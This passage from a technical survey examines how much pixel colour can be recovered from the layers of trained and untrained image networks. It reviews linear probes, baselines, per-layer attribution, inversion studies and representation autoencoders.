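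A low linear score can also come from an unsuitable target. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on OthelloGPT, a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent accurate at classifying whether they belonged to the player about to move, because the network encoded the board from that player's side. Using red, green and blue as the targets partly avoids this problem, because a linear readout of all three also gives a readout of brightness, red minus green, or any other weighted sum of them. These targets would still miss a network that encoded hue as an angle on the colour wheel, since red, green and blue are not linear functions of that angle.

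### Why an early layer almost guarantees a high score

The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters. Each covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, or 27 values, and the window moves one pixel at a time, so the layer keeps the photograph's full resolution. If one filter computes a weighted sum a and another has the opposite weights, subtracting their channels undoes the ReLU, as in the earlier red-minus-green example:

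ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a

If 54 of the layer's 64 channels used 27 independent filters and their opposites, a linear readout could recover the 27 sums and solve for all 27 values in the window, including the colours of the central pixel.

Trained networks learn filters of this kind. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) studied AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each filter, they found the one whose weights were most opposite, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for exact opposites. In the first layer these cosines centred on a clearly negative value, while for random filters the average was only slightly below zero. The difference shrank gradually in deeper layers. Shang and colleagues suggest that the early layers learn opposite filters to keep information the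 ReLU would discard.

They then built networks that produce both ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) from every filter, so that no second filter is needed. The learned pairs disappeared, which supports their explanation. They also reconstructed recognisable photographs from each of the first four layers by working backwards through the layers with a fixed linear formula, without fitting a decoder.

A readout can recover much of a channel's sum before the ReLU, a, without another channel that computes exactly −a. Since ReLU(a) = a/2 + |a|/2, the channel outputs half the original sum plus a distortion that depends only on the sum's size. If a follows a bell curve centred on zero, the output of this single channel accounts for 73 per cent of the variance in a. A readout with many channels can cancel much of the distortion by combining them.

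Shang and colleagues' evidence on pairs comes from AlexNet, so it does not establish that VGG16 relies on them. But VGG16's first layer does preserve colour. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* fitted linear maps from that layer to the image patches below it and found an R² of about 1.0. A stack that includes this layer will therefore score close to 1 even if every deeper layer has lost all colour. ResNet-50 is a less extreme case because its first layer has 64 filters for 147 input values and moves two pixels at a time, which limits the detail its shared readout can recover.

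### What squared error rewards

A score below 1 may still be misleading about which colours are missing. In most photographs, red, green and blue rise and fall together as the light changes. If the three have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 with one another, their average, brightness, accounts for 93 per cent of the total variance. A readout that produced a perfect black-and-white version of every photograph would therefore have an R² of 0.93.

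The remedy is to report separate scores for brightness and for colour differences such as red minus green and blue minus yellow. This needs no new regression, because ridge weights are a linear function of the target. With the same λ, subtracting the green estimate from the red one gives exactly the same result as a regression on red minus green.

Fine texture also has little effect on squared error. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) cites measurements showing that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power of each component to a quarter but brings four times as many components, so every doubling contributes about the same variance. A photograph 224 pixels wide has frequencies from 1 to 112 cycles, or nearly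 seven doublings. The highest doubling, from 56 to 112 cycles, contains about three quarters of the independent numbers in the image but only about a seventh of its variance. If the law held exactly, a readout could lose all of this detail and still score about 0.85.

Whether a layer with a high colour score also keeps the information a task needs depends on the task, because the useful patterns are not always the ones that explain the most pixel variance. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) split images into the patterns that explain the most pixel variance and those that explain the least, then trained classifiers on each part. The low-variance part gave higher accuracy at every split. By contrast, *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) places the useful information for reading handwriting among the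 high-variance patterns.

The same bias can reverse comparisons between encoders. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* compared the filters of a trained ResNet-18 with random ones, in a simplified model where both R² and mutual information have exact formulas. The two measures ranked the trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. Mutual information counts every direction in which the filters can resolve a difference, including faint ones, whereas R² weights each direction by its variance.

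When the activations don't determine a pixel's colour, the guess with the lowest average squared error is a compromise between the possible colours. Suppose the activations show that a pixel belongs to a car that is equally likely to be red (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) or blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Guessing red gives a total squared error of 0 half the time and 1.28 the other half, an average of 0.64. Guessing the midpoint, a dull purple (0.5, 0.1, 0.5), always gives 0.32. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) states the general rule that the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the images that could explain the data, weighted by how likely they are. This average often looks unlike any real image. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) uses the same reasoning to explain why textures come out as uniform patches, since averaging many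 possible arrangements of grass blades gives plain green.

A linear readout can only approximate this average, but it also tends to produce washed-out colours. These may mean that the activations leave the colour uncertain, that they encode it nonlinearly, or that a large ridge penalty has shrunk the readout's weights.

### Baselines

An R² of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the scores of simpler predictors on the same photographs. The simplest one always predicts the mean colour of the training pixels. It scores zero, or slightly less if the test photographs have a different mean colour.

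A blurred copy of the photograph is a more demanding baseline. For a layer with a 7 by 7 grid, one makes the copy by fitting 147 colour values, three per cell, to each photograph separately by least squares, so that the enlarged grid matches the photograph as closely as bilinear enlargement allows. No shared readout from that layer can score higher, because its output is also a 7 by 7 grid of colours enlarged in this way. If the blurred copy scores 0.60 and the layer scores 0.54, the layer has recovered 90 per cent of the variance that it could have recovered, although comparing its score with 1 would suggest that it had lost almost half of the colour.

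As a check, the raw pixels can be added to the stack. The score should then be essentially 1, because a readout could put a weight of 1 on the pixel's own red value and ignore everything else. A lower score points to a mistake, such as a shifted grid or too strong a penalty. In the actual experiment, the photograph must stay out of the stack, whether as an extra "layer" or through the upsampler, because the readout could copy the colours from it. Crediting any of the score to training also requires a baseline from the same network with untrained weights.

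### What each layer adds

The score for a stack of layers does not show how much each layer contributed. The layers' separate scores do not add up to it, because the layers share much of the same information. Suppose an early layer scores 0.90 alone, a late layer scores 0.60 alone, and the two together score 0.94. The late layer's contribution is 0.60 if measured by what it predicts alone, but 0.04 if measured by what it adds to the early layer.

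Hewitt and colleagues call the second kind of measurement conditional probing. They fit one probe to a baseline and another to the baseline combined with the layer under study, then subtract the first score from the second. Researchers used to score the layer alone and subtract the baseline's score, which penalises a layer for lacking information the baseline already supplies. In the example, that method would give the late layer −0.30.

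The choice of method can change the apparent effect of depth. With the older method, usable information about parts of speech in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer after the input to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a larger language model, Hewitt and colleagues found that the part already available from the input layer decayed, while the rest persisted into the deeper layers.

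Raw pixels can't serve as the baseline for colour prediction, because they already determine the pixel colours and every layer would add zero. A language model's input layer can serve as the baseline for predicting parts of speech because it leaves some of them undecided. VGG16's first layer would be almost as bad a baseline as raw pixels. If it scores 0.99 alone, the other layers can add at most 0.01 in total, however much colour information they contain. Adding the layers from deepest to shallowest avoids this problem and shows how much each finer grid adds to the coarser ones. Leaving out one layer at a time measures the colour information that only that layer supplies, which may be close to zero for every layer if each has a near-duplicate.

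Another option is to average each predictor's gain in R² over every order of entry, which avoids picking a single order. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1980 proposal by Lindeman and colleagues. The result is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) recommends it over the "first come first serve" division that a single order produces. In the two-layer example, the early layer gets 0.62, the average of 0.90 and 0.34, and the late layer gets 0.32, for a total of 0.94.

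Five layers can enter in 120 orders, but these involve only 31 different combinations of layers. The matrix HᵀH from the ridge regression contains the entries needed for all of them, so leaving out a layer only requires deleting its rows and columns and solving again. The penalty λ should be chosen separately for each combination, because a smaller set of layers may need a different value.

A layer's share can be negative on new photographs. In a toy regression with three predictors, *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) found a total R² of 0.92 on test data even though the third predictor made the predictions worse. A deep layer with 2,048 channels and little colour information could also make predictions worse by fitting chance patterns in the training set. Because the share is an average over the orders in which layers can be added, it also doesn't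 show how much the layers overlap. A share of 0.32 could belong to a layer that always adds 0.32, or to one that adds 0.60 alone and 0.04 after its neighbour.

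## How much colour can be read at each depth

Since 2014, several groups have reconstructed images from the activations of trained networks. Most used one layer at a time and a method more powerful than a linear map, so their methods differed from the predictor described so far.

### A linear readout from AlexNet

*Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the oldest experiments on this topic, and the closest to it. The experiment used ridge regression to predict pixel colours from the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, after the network's usual training on ImageNet. This layer comes after the five convolutional layers. Each of its 4,096 activations depends on every position in the last convolutional grid, so the layer is a single list of numbers for the whole photograph, with no grid of its own.

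A shared readout would give every pixel the same colour here. Razavian and colleagues instead fitted separate weights for each pixel position. They shrank the photographs to 46 by 46 pixels, which left 6,348 colour values to predict in each. They used 49,000 photographs to fit one regression per value, with about 26 million weights in total. The mean absolute error on 1,000 other photographs was 0.12.

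It is hard to tell how good a mean absolute error of 0.12 is, because Razavian and colleagues gave baselines for another of their tasks, locating points on faces, but none for colour. If the colours run from 0 to 1 and the errors follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.023. R² is then about 0.55 if the colours have a variance of 0.05, but only 0.25 if shrinking the photographs has smoothed away enough texture to bring the variance down to 0.03. Part of either score could come from the 6,348 constants and not from the activations.

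The layer also keeps some information about position. With the same method, Razavian and colleagues predicted which of 21 classes (20 kinds of object and the background) each cell of a 30 by 30 grid belonged to. Their mean precision was 20.7, compared with 47.5 for the best specialised system of the time.

### Searching for an image with the same activations

Two other groups inverted AlexNet with nonlinear methods at about the same time and came to different conclusions about colour in its deep layers.

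Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did not train a decoder at all. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activations as the original photograph. Many images can do this, including some that barely resemble a natural picture, so the search minimised a sum of three terms:

mismatch in activations + penalty for extreme pixel values + penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels

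The search covered 100 photographs at each of AlexNet's 20 processing steps, counting convolutions, ReLUs and pooling separately. Pictures recovered from the convolutional layers were faithful but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers showed parts of the original object, sometimes in several copies and in the wrong places.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's error figures can't show how much colour survived, because they compare activations, not pixels. With the penalty they preferred for each layer, the error was 10.0 per cent at the first convolution, where the reconstruction was almost a copy of the photograph, but 8.5 per cent at the last layer, where it was a jumble of parts.

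*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), an extended version by Mahendran and Vedaldi, defended this choice. They wanted to know what a layer ignores, so the ideal result was an image that differed from the original but had the same activations. They ran the search on VGG16 several times, starting from different noise. For an abstract pattern, reconstructions from deep layers had similar textures, but the colours of the patches at a given location changed between runs. Badger's later search on ResNet-50 similarly produced a dalmatian with different spots. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the fully connected layers also had large green areas. They suspected that the network caused these, since their penalties treat all three colours alike.

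The channels in AlexNet's early layers form two groups that do not exchange information until after the second convolution. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from each group alone, one group gave mostly blurry colour and the other mostly sharp differences between light and dark. The training did not directly encourage this split.

### Training a decoder on many images

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of nearly the same network. Each decoder was a neural network that took a layer's activations as input and produced an image. Training minimised the squared pixel error over ImageNet's training photographs, so, as in the example of the red or blue car, a decoder tends towards the average of all the images that could have produced the activations.

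These decoders recovered colour and the rough position of objects from every layer, including the last, which represents an image of 154,587 values with only 1,000 class scores. The reconstruction error is the distance between the reconstruction and the photograph, divided by the average distance between two test photographs. It roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, which reduces 9,216 values to 4,096 and has no spatial grid.

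Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their pictures with Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier ones, which were sharper. However, they judged that colour and position were "completely lost" in the earlier pictures from the higher layers. Their own pictures had much lower pixel errors, but this measure favoured their method because they had trained their decoders to minimise pixel error, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's search never compared pixels.

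### Why the two methods disagreed about colour

Both results can be right. Suppose a layer has two activations for a pixel. One is ten times the pixel's brightness, and the other is a tenth of the difference between red and green. A reddish pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a difference of 0.4 gives activations of 5 and 0.04. A grey pixel of the same brightness gives 5 and 0. The pairs differ by only 0.8 per cent, so a search that leaves a mismatch of several per cent can end at either colour. The penalties and the starting noise then determine which one it produces.

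A decoder trained on many pixels would learn to multiply the second activation by ten and recover the difference of 0.4 exactly. So Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures suggest that AlexNet's deep activations change little when colours change, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's suggest that this small change is reliable enough for a trained decoder to predict colour from it.

Another possible explanation is that the decoder guesses. Mahendran and Vedaldi warned that a trained decoder may return an average image, which hides the range of images that a layer treats as equivalent. Dosovitskiy and Brox found direct evidence that decoders can add colour. They trained some decoders on hand-designed image features such as HOG, which records the directions of edges in each cell of the image, computed from black-and-white versions of the photographs. These decoders still often gave sky, sea, grass and trees the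 right colours, but elsewhere they left the picture grey or chose the wrong colour.

The HOG decoder's error was 0.24. The squared distance between two unrelated photographs is about twice the variance, so that error corresponds to an R² of very roughly 1 − 2 × 0.24², or 0.88. A decoder can apparently score that well without any colour information.

The best evidence that the decoder doesn't just guess colour from shape is a small test by Dosovitskiy and Brox. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, then passed all three through AlexNet. The reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores had the right colours, even for the blue apple, although the shape was the same each time. Most of this information came from the low scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero damaged the picture less than keeping only those five. The test is strong evidence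 that the last layer can carry colour, but one apple can't show how accurately it does so for ordinary photographs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. They could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. That layer is therefore large enough to hold nearly the whole image, and the blur in the earlier reconstructions comes from AlexNet's original weights.

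### Colour in the pattern of active channels

Dosovitskiy and Brox also replaced every non-zero activation in a layer with the same positive number, which kept only the pattern of active and inactive channels. In the first two fully connected layers, this hardly changed the quality of the reconstructions. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more harm. These results suggest that much of the information in those layers is in which channels are active.

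A linear readout depends on the size of each activation, but its weighted sum can also use the pattern of which channels are active. Suppose nine channels become active when a pixel's red value passes 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A pixel with a red value of 0.55 activates five of them. Giving each active channel a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1 produces an estimate of 0.5, and adding a constant of 0.05 corrects the error. With many channels and different thresholds, a linear map can therefore read a graded colour from on-off signals. Razavian and colleagues' regression used the first of these fully connected layers, and it would be easy to repeat with the activations reduced to ones and zeros.

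### Layer by layer through a transformer

Work on this question in 2026 mostly uses transformers and supports the development of representation autoencoders. These combine a frozen, pretrained image network with a decoder that turns the network's activations back into pixels. An image generator can produce activations for the decoder to turn into a picture. Colour or detail that the frozen network has lost will be hard to restore, so developers measure the loss.

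In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much colour can be read at each depth of SigLIP 2, a transformer trained to match images with text. The model divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and keeps that grid at every depth. From the first layer to the last, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet rose from 12.8 to 86.3 per cent, while the PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. The mean squared error therefore grew more than sevenfold. If the colours had a variance of 0.05, R² would have fallen from about 0.98 to 0.84.

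These scores are not comparable with those of a linear readout, because Tong and colleagues produced the pictures with a decoder network trained on 3 million images. They call the experiment linear probing, but only the classifier was linear. They also note that more or better-chosen training data can reduce the loss of fidelity.

In *IDEAL*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested five depths of a 24-layer SigLIP 2 model. They first replaced each patch's activations with the nearest entry from a learned list, because some image generators need a fixed vocabulary. A decoder then reconstructed the activations and used them to reconstruct the picture.

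| Layer | ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier | Reconstruction score (rFID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.7% | 0.69 |
| 12 | 51.4% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 74.8% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 81.6% | 0.75 |
| 24 | 83.4% | 0.85 |

The deepest layer gives the worst pictures, as it did for Tong and colleagues, but the best ones come from layer 12 rather than layer 8. The score in the table, rFID, is a poor guide to colour. It uses another network's representations to compare the overall statistics of the reconstructions and the originals, but doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. If a test set had equal numbers of red and blue cars, a decoder that swapped their colours could still get a good rFID despite large pixel errors.

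Chen and colleagues then built a system that combines layers 8 and 24 before the replacement step. Its rFID was 0.61, better than that of any single layer in their test. They also trained the system's codes to reproduce both layers' activations, so the gain may not come entirely from the extra layer.

### Adding layers instead of stacking them

RAEv2 comes closest to the hypercolumn, since it predicts pixels from many layers of a frozen network at once. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, built it mainly on DINOv3-L, a transformer with 24 layers. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each layer gives 1,024 numbers at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. RAEv2 adds up the outputs of the last K layers, channel by channel:

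x = z₍L−K+1₎ + … + z₍L₎

Here L is the number of layers and z is a layer's output. When K is 1, the sum includes only the last layer, as in the original representation autoencoder. The sum has the same size for any K and adds no weights to fit.

The system also applies layer normalisation, which usually shifts and rescales the numbers at each patch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Singh, Zheng and colleagues do not say whether it does this before or after adding the layers together. Normalising first would give every layer a similar influence on the sum. Normalising afterwards would give layers with large activations more influence, and averaging the layers instead of summing them would make practically no difference, because the normalisation would remove the factor of K.

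Each version has its own decoder, trained on ImageNet with DINOv3-L left unchanged. The third column of the table below gives the R² that corresponds to each PSNR for colours with a variance of 0.05.

| Layers added | PSNR (decibels) | Approximate R² | ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 19.44 | 0.77 | 85.29% |
| Last 4 | 20.50 | 0.82 | 85.15% |
| Last 6 | 21.92 | 0.87 | 85.14% |
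| Last 8 | 23.30 | 0.91 | 85.10% |
| Last 23 | 27.03 | 0.96 | 85.24% |

The paper's main comparison is with the original system, which read only the last layer of a different network, DINOv2-B, and reached 18.93 decibels. That comparison mixes the effects of reading more layers and changing the network. Every row of the table uses DINOv3-L, which avoids this problem. Going from 2 layers to 23 cut the mean squared error by about 83 per cent, while the linear classifier's accuracy barely changed.

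The result is impressive for a frozen network. Singh, Zheng and colleagues list PSNR scores for four other systems that adapt a pretrained network or its training for reconstruction. One scored 28.54 decibels, and the other three scored between 21.30 and 26.20.

The reconstruction score depends on the decoder as well as the layers. When Singh, Zheng and colleagues trained the decoder on additional images, the score with 23 layers rose from 27.04 to 29.13 decibels. The activations were the same, so the lower score had understated what they contained. The best generated images came from adding only 7 layers, which gave a lower reconstruction score of 22.57 decibels.

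### What a sum can hide from a linear readout

Joining all 24 layers end to end into a hypercolumn gives 24,576 numbers per patch. Singh, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this loses nothing, but they rejected it because so many numbers would be hard for a generator to learn. A colour readout has no generator, so this objection doesn't apply.

For a linear readout, adding layers is a restricted form of stacking them. With two layers and one set of weights w,

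w · (z₁ + z₂) = w · z₁ + w · z₂

A linear readout from the sum of two layers' activations must have the same weight for a channel in both layers, while a readout from the stacked activations can have a different weight for each. If a channel held 0.6 in one layer and −0.6 in the other, the sum would be zero and the information would be gone from that channel, but the stack would keep both values. Without a penalty on the weights, a linear readout from the stack therefore always fits the training pixels at least as well as one from the sum.

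Singh, Zheng and colleagues also tried a method that makes exact cancellation unlikely. They concatenated the layers and used a fixed random matrix to reduce the result to 1,024 numbers per patch. This scored between 0.05 and 0.36 decibels higher than plain addition in the four cases they compared. Cancellation therefore seems to lower their decoder's score only slightly, although it might lower a linear readout's score more.

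Addition probably works as well as it does because a transformer's layers share their channels. As in ResNet-50, each block adds a correction to its input. If the system adds the raw outputs, the sum of the last three layers is

3 × (output of the first of the three) + 2 × (next correction) + 1 × (last correction)

Adding layers therefore strengthens the older content relative to the newer corrections. This would make fine detail easier to recover even where the last layer still contained traces of it. ResNet-50's five grids have different sizes and between 64 and 2,048 channels, so they can't be added without first converting them to a common shape. Resizing and stacking them is simpler.

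### What a linear readout of a convolutional network still has to show

In studies that compare depths, deeper layers generally give worse reconstructions, although the order of the early layers depends on the score used. Decoders trained on pixels still recovered much of the picture from the deepest layer tested. Combining layers gave better pictures than using the deepest layer alone. However, none of these experiments had all four features of the readout described here.

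| Study | Convolutional network | Several layers at once | Linear readout | Score based on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razavian and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tong and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, depth test | No | No | No | No |
| Singh, Zheng and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

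Two studies mentioned earlier each fill part of the gap. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* uses linear maps to recover each layer's own input, and *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* uses nonlinear decoders for ResNet-50.

The experiment should first try to reproduce the decline with depth. In SigLIP 2 the grid stays the same size, so a fall in the score can't come from a coarser grid. In ResNet-50 the grid shrinks with depth, so each layer's score has to be compared with that of the blurred copy at the same grid size. The experiment should also score brightness and colour differences separately. The scores in the table above don't separate them, so a fall in PSNR could mostly reflect lost texture, with broad areas of colour still intact.

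RAEv2's gain from extra layers is harder to test in ResNet-50, because adding the first convolution will almost certainly raise the score. A more informative test would add the deeper layers from coarsest to finest and check whether the colour scores come closer to the limit that each grid size sets.

The apple test would also be worth repeating with many photographs. A researcher could fit the linear readout on ordinary images, freeze its weights, and then apply it to new images whose hues have been shifted. If the predicted colours follow the shift, the readout is using colour information that remains in the activations, but if it still predicts red for an apple that has been turned blue, it is inferring the colour from the shape.

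## How much of the readable colour comes from training

Colour can reach a network's later layers even if the network has learned nothing. To find out what training contributed to a colour score, a researcher needs a random-weight control, which is the same architecture with its weights drawn at random. The control processes the same photographs and gets its own readout, fitted in the same way. The effect of training on the score is then

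gap = R²(trained) − R²(untrained)

If the trained stack scores 0.90 and the untrained stack 0.88, training has added only 0.02 to the score. If the untrained stack instead scores 0.95, training has made the colours harder to read.

Comparison with an untrained network matters more for colour than for object classes. There is no particular reason for an untrained network to separate horses from dogs, but pixel colours are its input, so they stay readable unless its layers destroy them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a random encoder that stays close to its input can score highly without having learned anything.

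Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each contained one textured shape in one of seven colours, and fitted a linear classifier to name the colour from a network's activations. Guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. The classifier was always right with an untrained ResNet-50 and with the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Naming one of seven colours is much easier than predicting every pixel, but the result means that readable colour in ResNet-50 can't be treated as a sign of learning.

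ResNet-50 follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales every channel using averages collected during training. An untrained control network has no such averages, so the researcher has to estimate them by running photographs through it. The researcher also has to choose the ridge penalty λ separately for each network, because a value that suits the trained activations may shrink the predictor's weights too much when it is fitted to the untrained ones. A single random initialisation may be unusually good or bad, so the control should average the results from several.

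### An untrained VGG in 2016

Kun He, Yan Wang and John Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, asked how much the pictures recovered from trained networks depended on training. They replaced the weights of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16, with random numbers. They searched for matching images as Mahendran and Vedaldi had, but without the penalties that favour natural-looking images.

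The untrained network gave better pictures than the trained one. With the untrained network, the search recovered a photograph of a monkey accurately from every one of the 16 convolutional layers, and recovered its rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. With the trained network, it could rarely recover even the contours from the last pooling layer. At one deep layer, the search produced a better picture within 100 steps on the untrained network than in 2,000 steps on the trained one.

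The main version of the untrained network used selected random weights. For each layer in turn, He, Wang and Hopcroft drew several sets of weights and kept the set that best reconstructed the monkey. In the reviews published by NIPS, which accepted the paper in 2016, one referee questioned whether the result still counted as a random network. The paper partly answers this objection with a test on a photograph of a girl, in which purely random weights also gave lower reconstruction errors than trained ones. The referees also found the evaluation too limited, and one asked what would happen with a ResNet.

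The result is weaker evidence about what information the activations contain than the pictures suggest. As the earlier brightness and red-minus-green example showed, this kind of search can miss a colour that changes the activations only slightly, even if a trained decoder could read it. Random filters probably respond more evenly to different changes in an image than trained filters do, which would make the search easier. The trained VGG-19's activations may therefore have contained colour and detail that the search missed because they affected the activations too little.

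### How much of its input each layer preserves

Ten years later, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi published a much larger comparison in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG16 and ResNet-50, and four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

For each layer, a linear decoder predicts a patch of the layer's input from the layer's activations at that position, one per output channel. A 3 by 3 window over 64 input channels gives a patch of 576 numbers. The decoder's weights come from an exact least-squares formula, so a low score can't result from stopping training too early.

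Only the first layer's patches contain pixels. A deeper layer could therefore score perfectly although the photograph's colours had disappeared three layers earlier.

In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first layer with a window larger than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. The other two networks were designed for efficiency. R² fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

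These drops overstate how much information a whole layer loses. A 3 by 3 layer with 512 channels in and out reduces each patch from 4,608 numbers to 512. But if the window moves one position at a time, each input position belongs to nine overlapping patches, and the output grid holds as many numbers as the input grid. Information that the decoder can't find at one position may be available at a neighbouring one.

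Effective compression, as Spiridonov and colleagues call it, predicted the score more consistently than depth did. It is the number of independent directions needed to explain 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Across the eight ImageNet networks with enough layers to test, its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. It also works better than counting channels, which cannot distinguish between the four 3 by 3 convolutions in ResNet-50's second group. All four turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but their scores differ widely.

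| Block in the second group | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The input to the second block's convolution varies in only about 450 directions, compared with nearly 900 for the first, so 128 channels can capture more of it.

### The gap between trained and random layers

Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and fitted a new decoder. On average across layers, the trained weights did worse than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The exceptions were the three versions of ResNet-18. The average gap (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

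Most of the gaps are small. ResNet-50's average was −0.003, and the paper treats differences below about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder. An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. In SqueezeNet, a small network for image classification, the average was −0.006, but training raised R² by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those with larger windows.

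Layers trained together with their decoders purely to reconstruct the patches scored higher than both the classification-trained and the random versions in nearly every case. Layers of the same width could therefore have kept more of their input than they did after classification training.

The gap also leaves out part of what training does, because only one layer gets random weights and its input still comes from trained layers. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. The average difference between the two versions was 0.124 with trained weights in the tested layer and 0.123 with random ones. Training had changed the layer's input, and the gap doesn't measure that change because it compares two sets of weights on the same input. The score of 0.98 may even mean that the earlier layers had left little variety to recover.

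A colour readout needs to be compared with one from a network in which every layer has random weights, because only that control shows the full effect of training on the layers between the photograph and the activations.

### Which changes to the weights matter

A NIPS referee asked whether the differences between trained and untrained networks came from supervised training or just from the statistics of the filters. Spiridonov and colleagues later tested a version of this by copying properties of the trained weights onto a random layer, one at a time.

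Two of these properties come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's weights into separate patterns. The singular vectors determine which input patterns the layer responds to and which mixture of channels carries each response, and the singular values determine how strong each response is. A third property is how often each channel is active after the ReLU. The table gives the average change in R² from copying each property, next to the gap for the fully trained weights.

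| Network | Trained minus random | Singular vectors | Singular values | Channel activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| VGG16 | −0.029 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |

Copying the singular vectors raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks, but copying the singular values or the channel activity lowered it in all 13. Training may help a decoder by tuning the filters to patterns that vary a lot in real images, but hurt it by making some responses much weaker than others and switching channels off more often.

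ResNet-50's tiny gap therefore seems to result from larger changes that nearly cancel. The effects don't have to add up to the gap, because the experiment copied each property separately and the properties may interact. In five of the nine ImageNet networks, copying a single property removed at least half of the squared gap, summed over layers. In AlexNet, copying channel activity removed 87 per cent of it. In VGG16 and ResNet-50, copying any single property removed less than half.

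### Random weights in transformers

Two 2026 studies found much larger effects in transformers, and both scored the reconstructed pixels. In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) randomised only the first step of SigLIP 2. This step, the patch embedding, is a linear map that turns the colours in each image patch into a list of numbers for the transformer's blocks. They left all the trained blocks unchanged and trained identical decoders on the activations at different depths.

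| Patch embedding | PSNR before the first block | PSNR after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 39.29 dB | 20.96 dB |
| Random | 39.68 dB | 24.66 dB |

The two embeddings preserved the image about equally well, so the difference arose inside the blocks. At the last layer, the random embedding cut the mean squared error by 57 per cent, which would raise R² from about 0.84 to 0.93 if the colours had a variance of 0.05.

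The random embedding feeds the trained blocks input they never received in training, so this network differs from an untrained one. Yan and colleagues suggest that familiar input triggers the blocks' learned processing, which gradually suppresses detail irrelevant to the image's meaning, and that the random embedding disrupts this processing. With the random embedding, the network also can no longer recognise images, so they use it only for diagnosis.

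The practical system keeps the original pathway and adds a second embedding, trained for reconstruction, which passes through the same frozen blocks. With DINOv2-B it reached 30.84 decibels, compared with 18.86 for the original representation autoencoder. The frozen blocks can evidently carry fine detail when they receive it in a suitable form.

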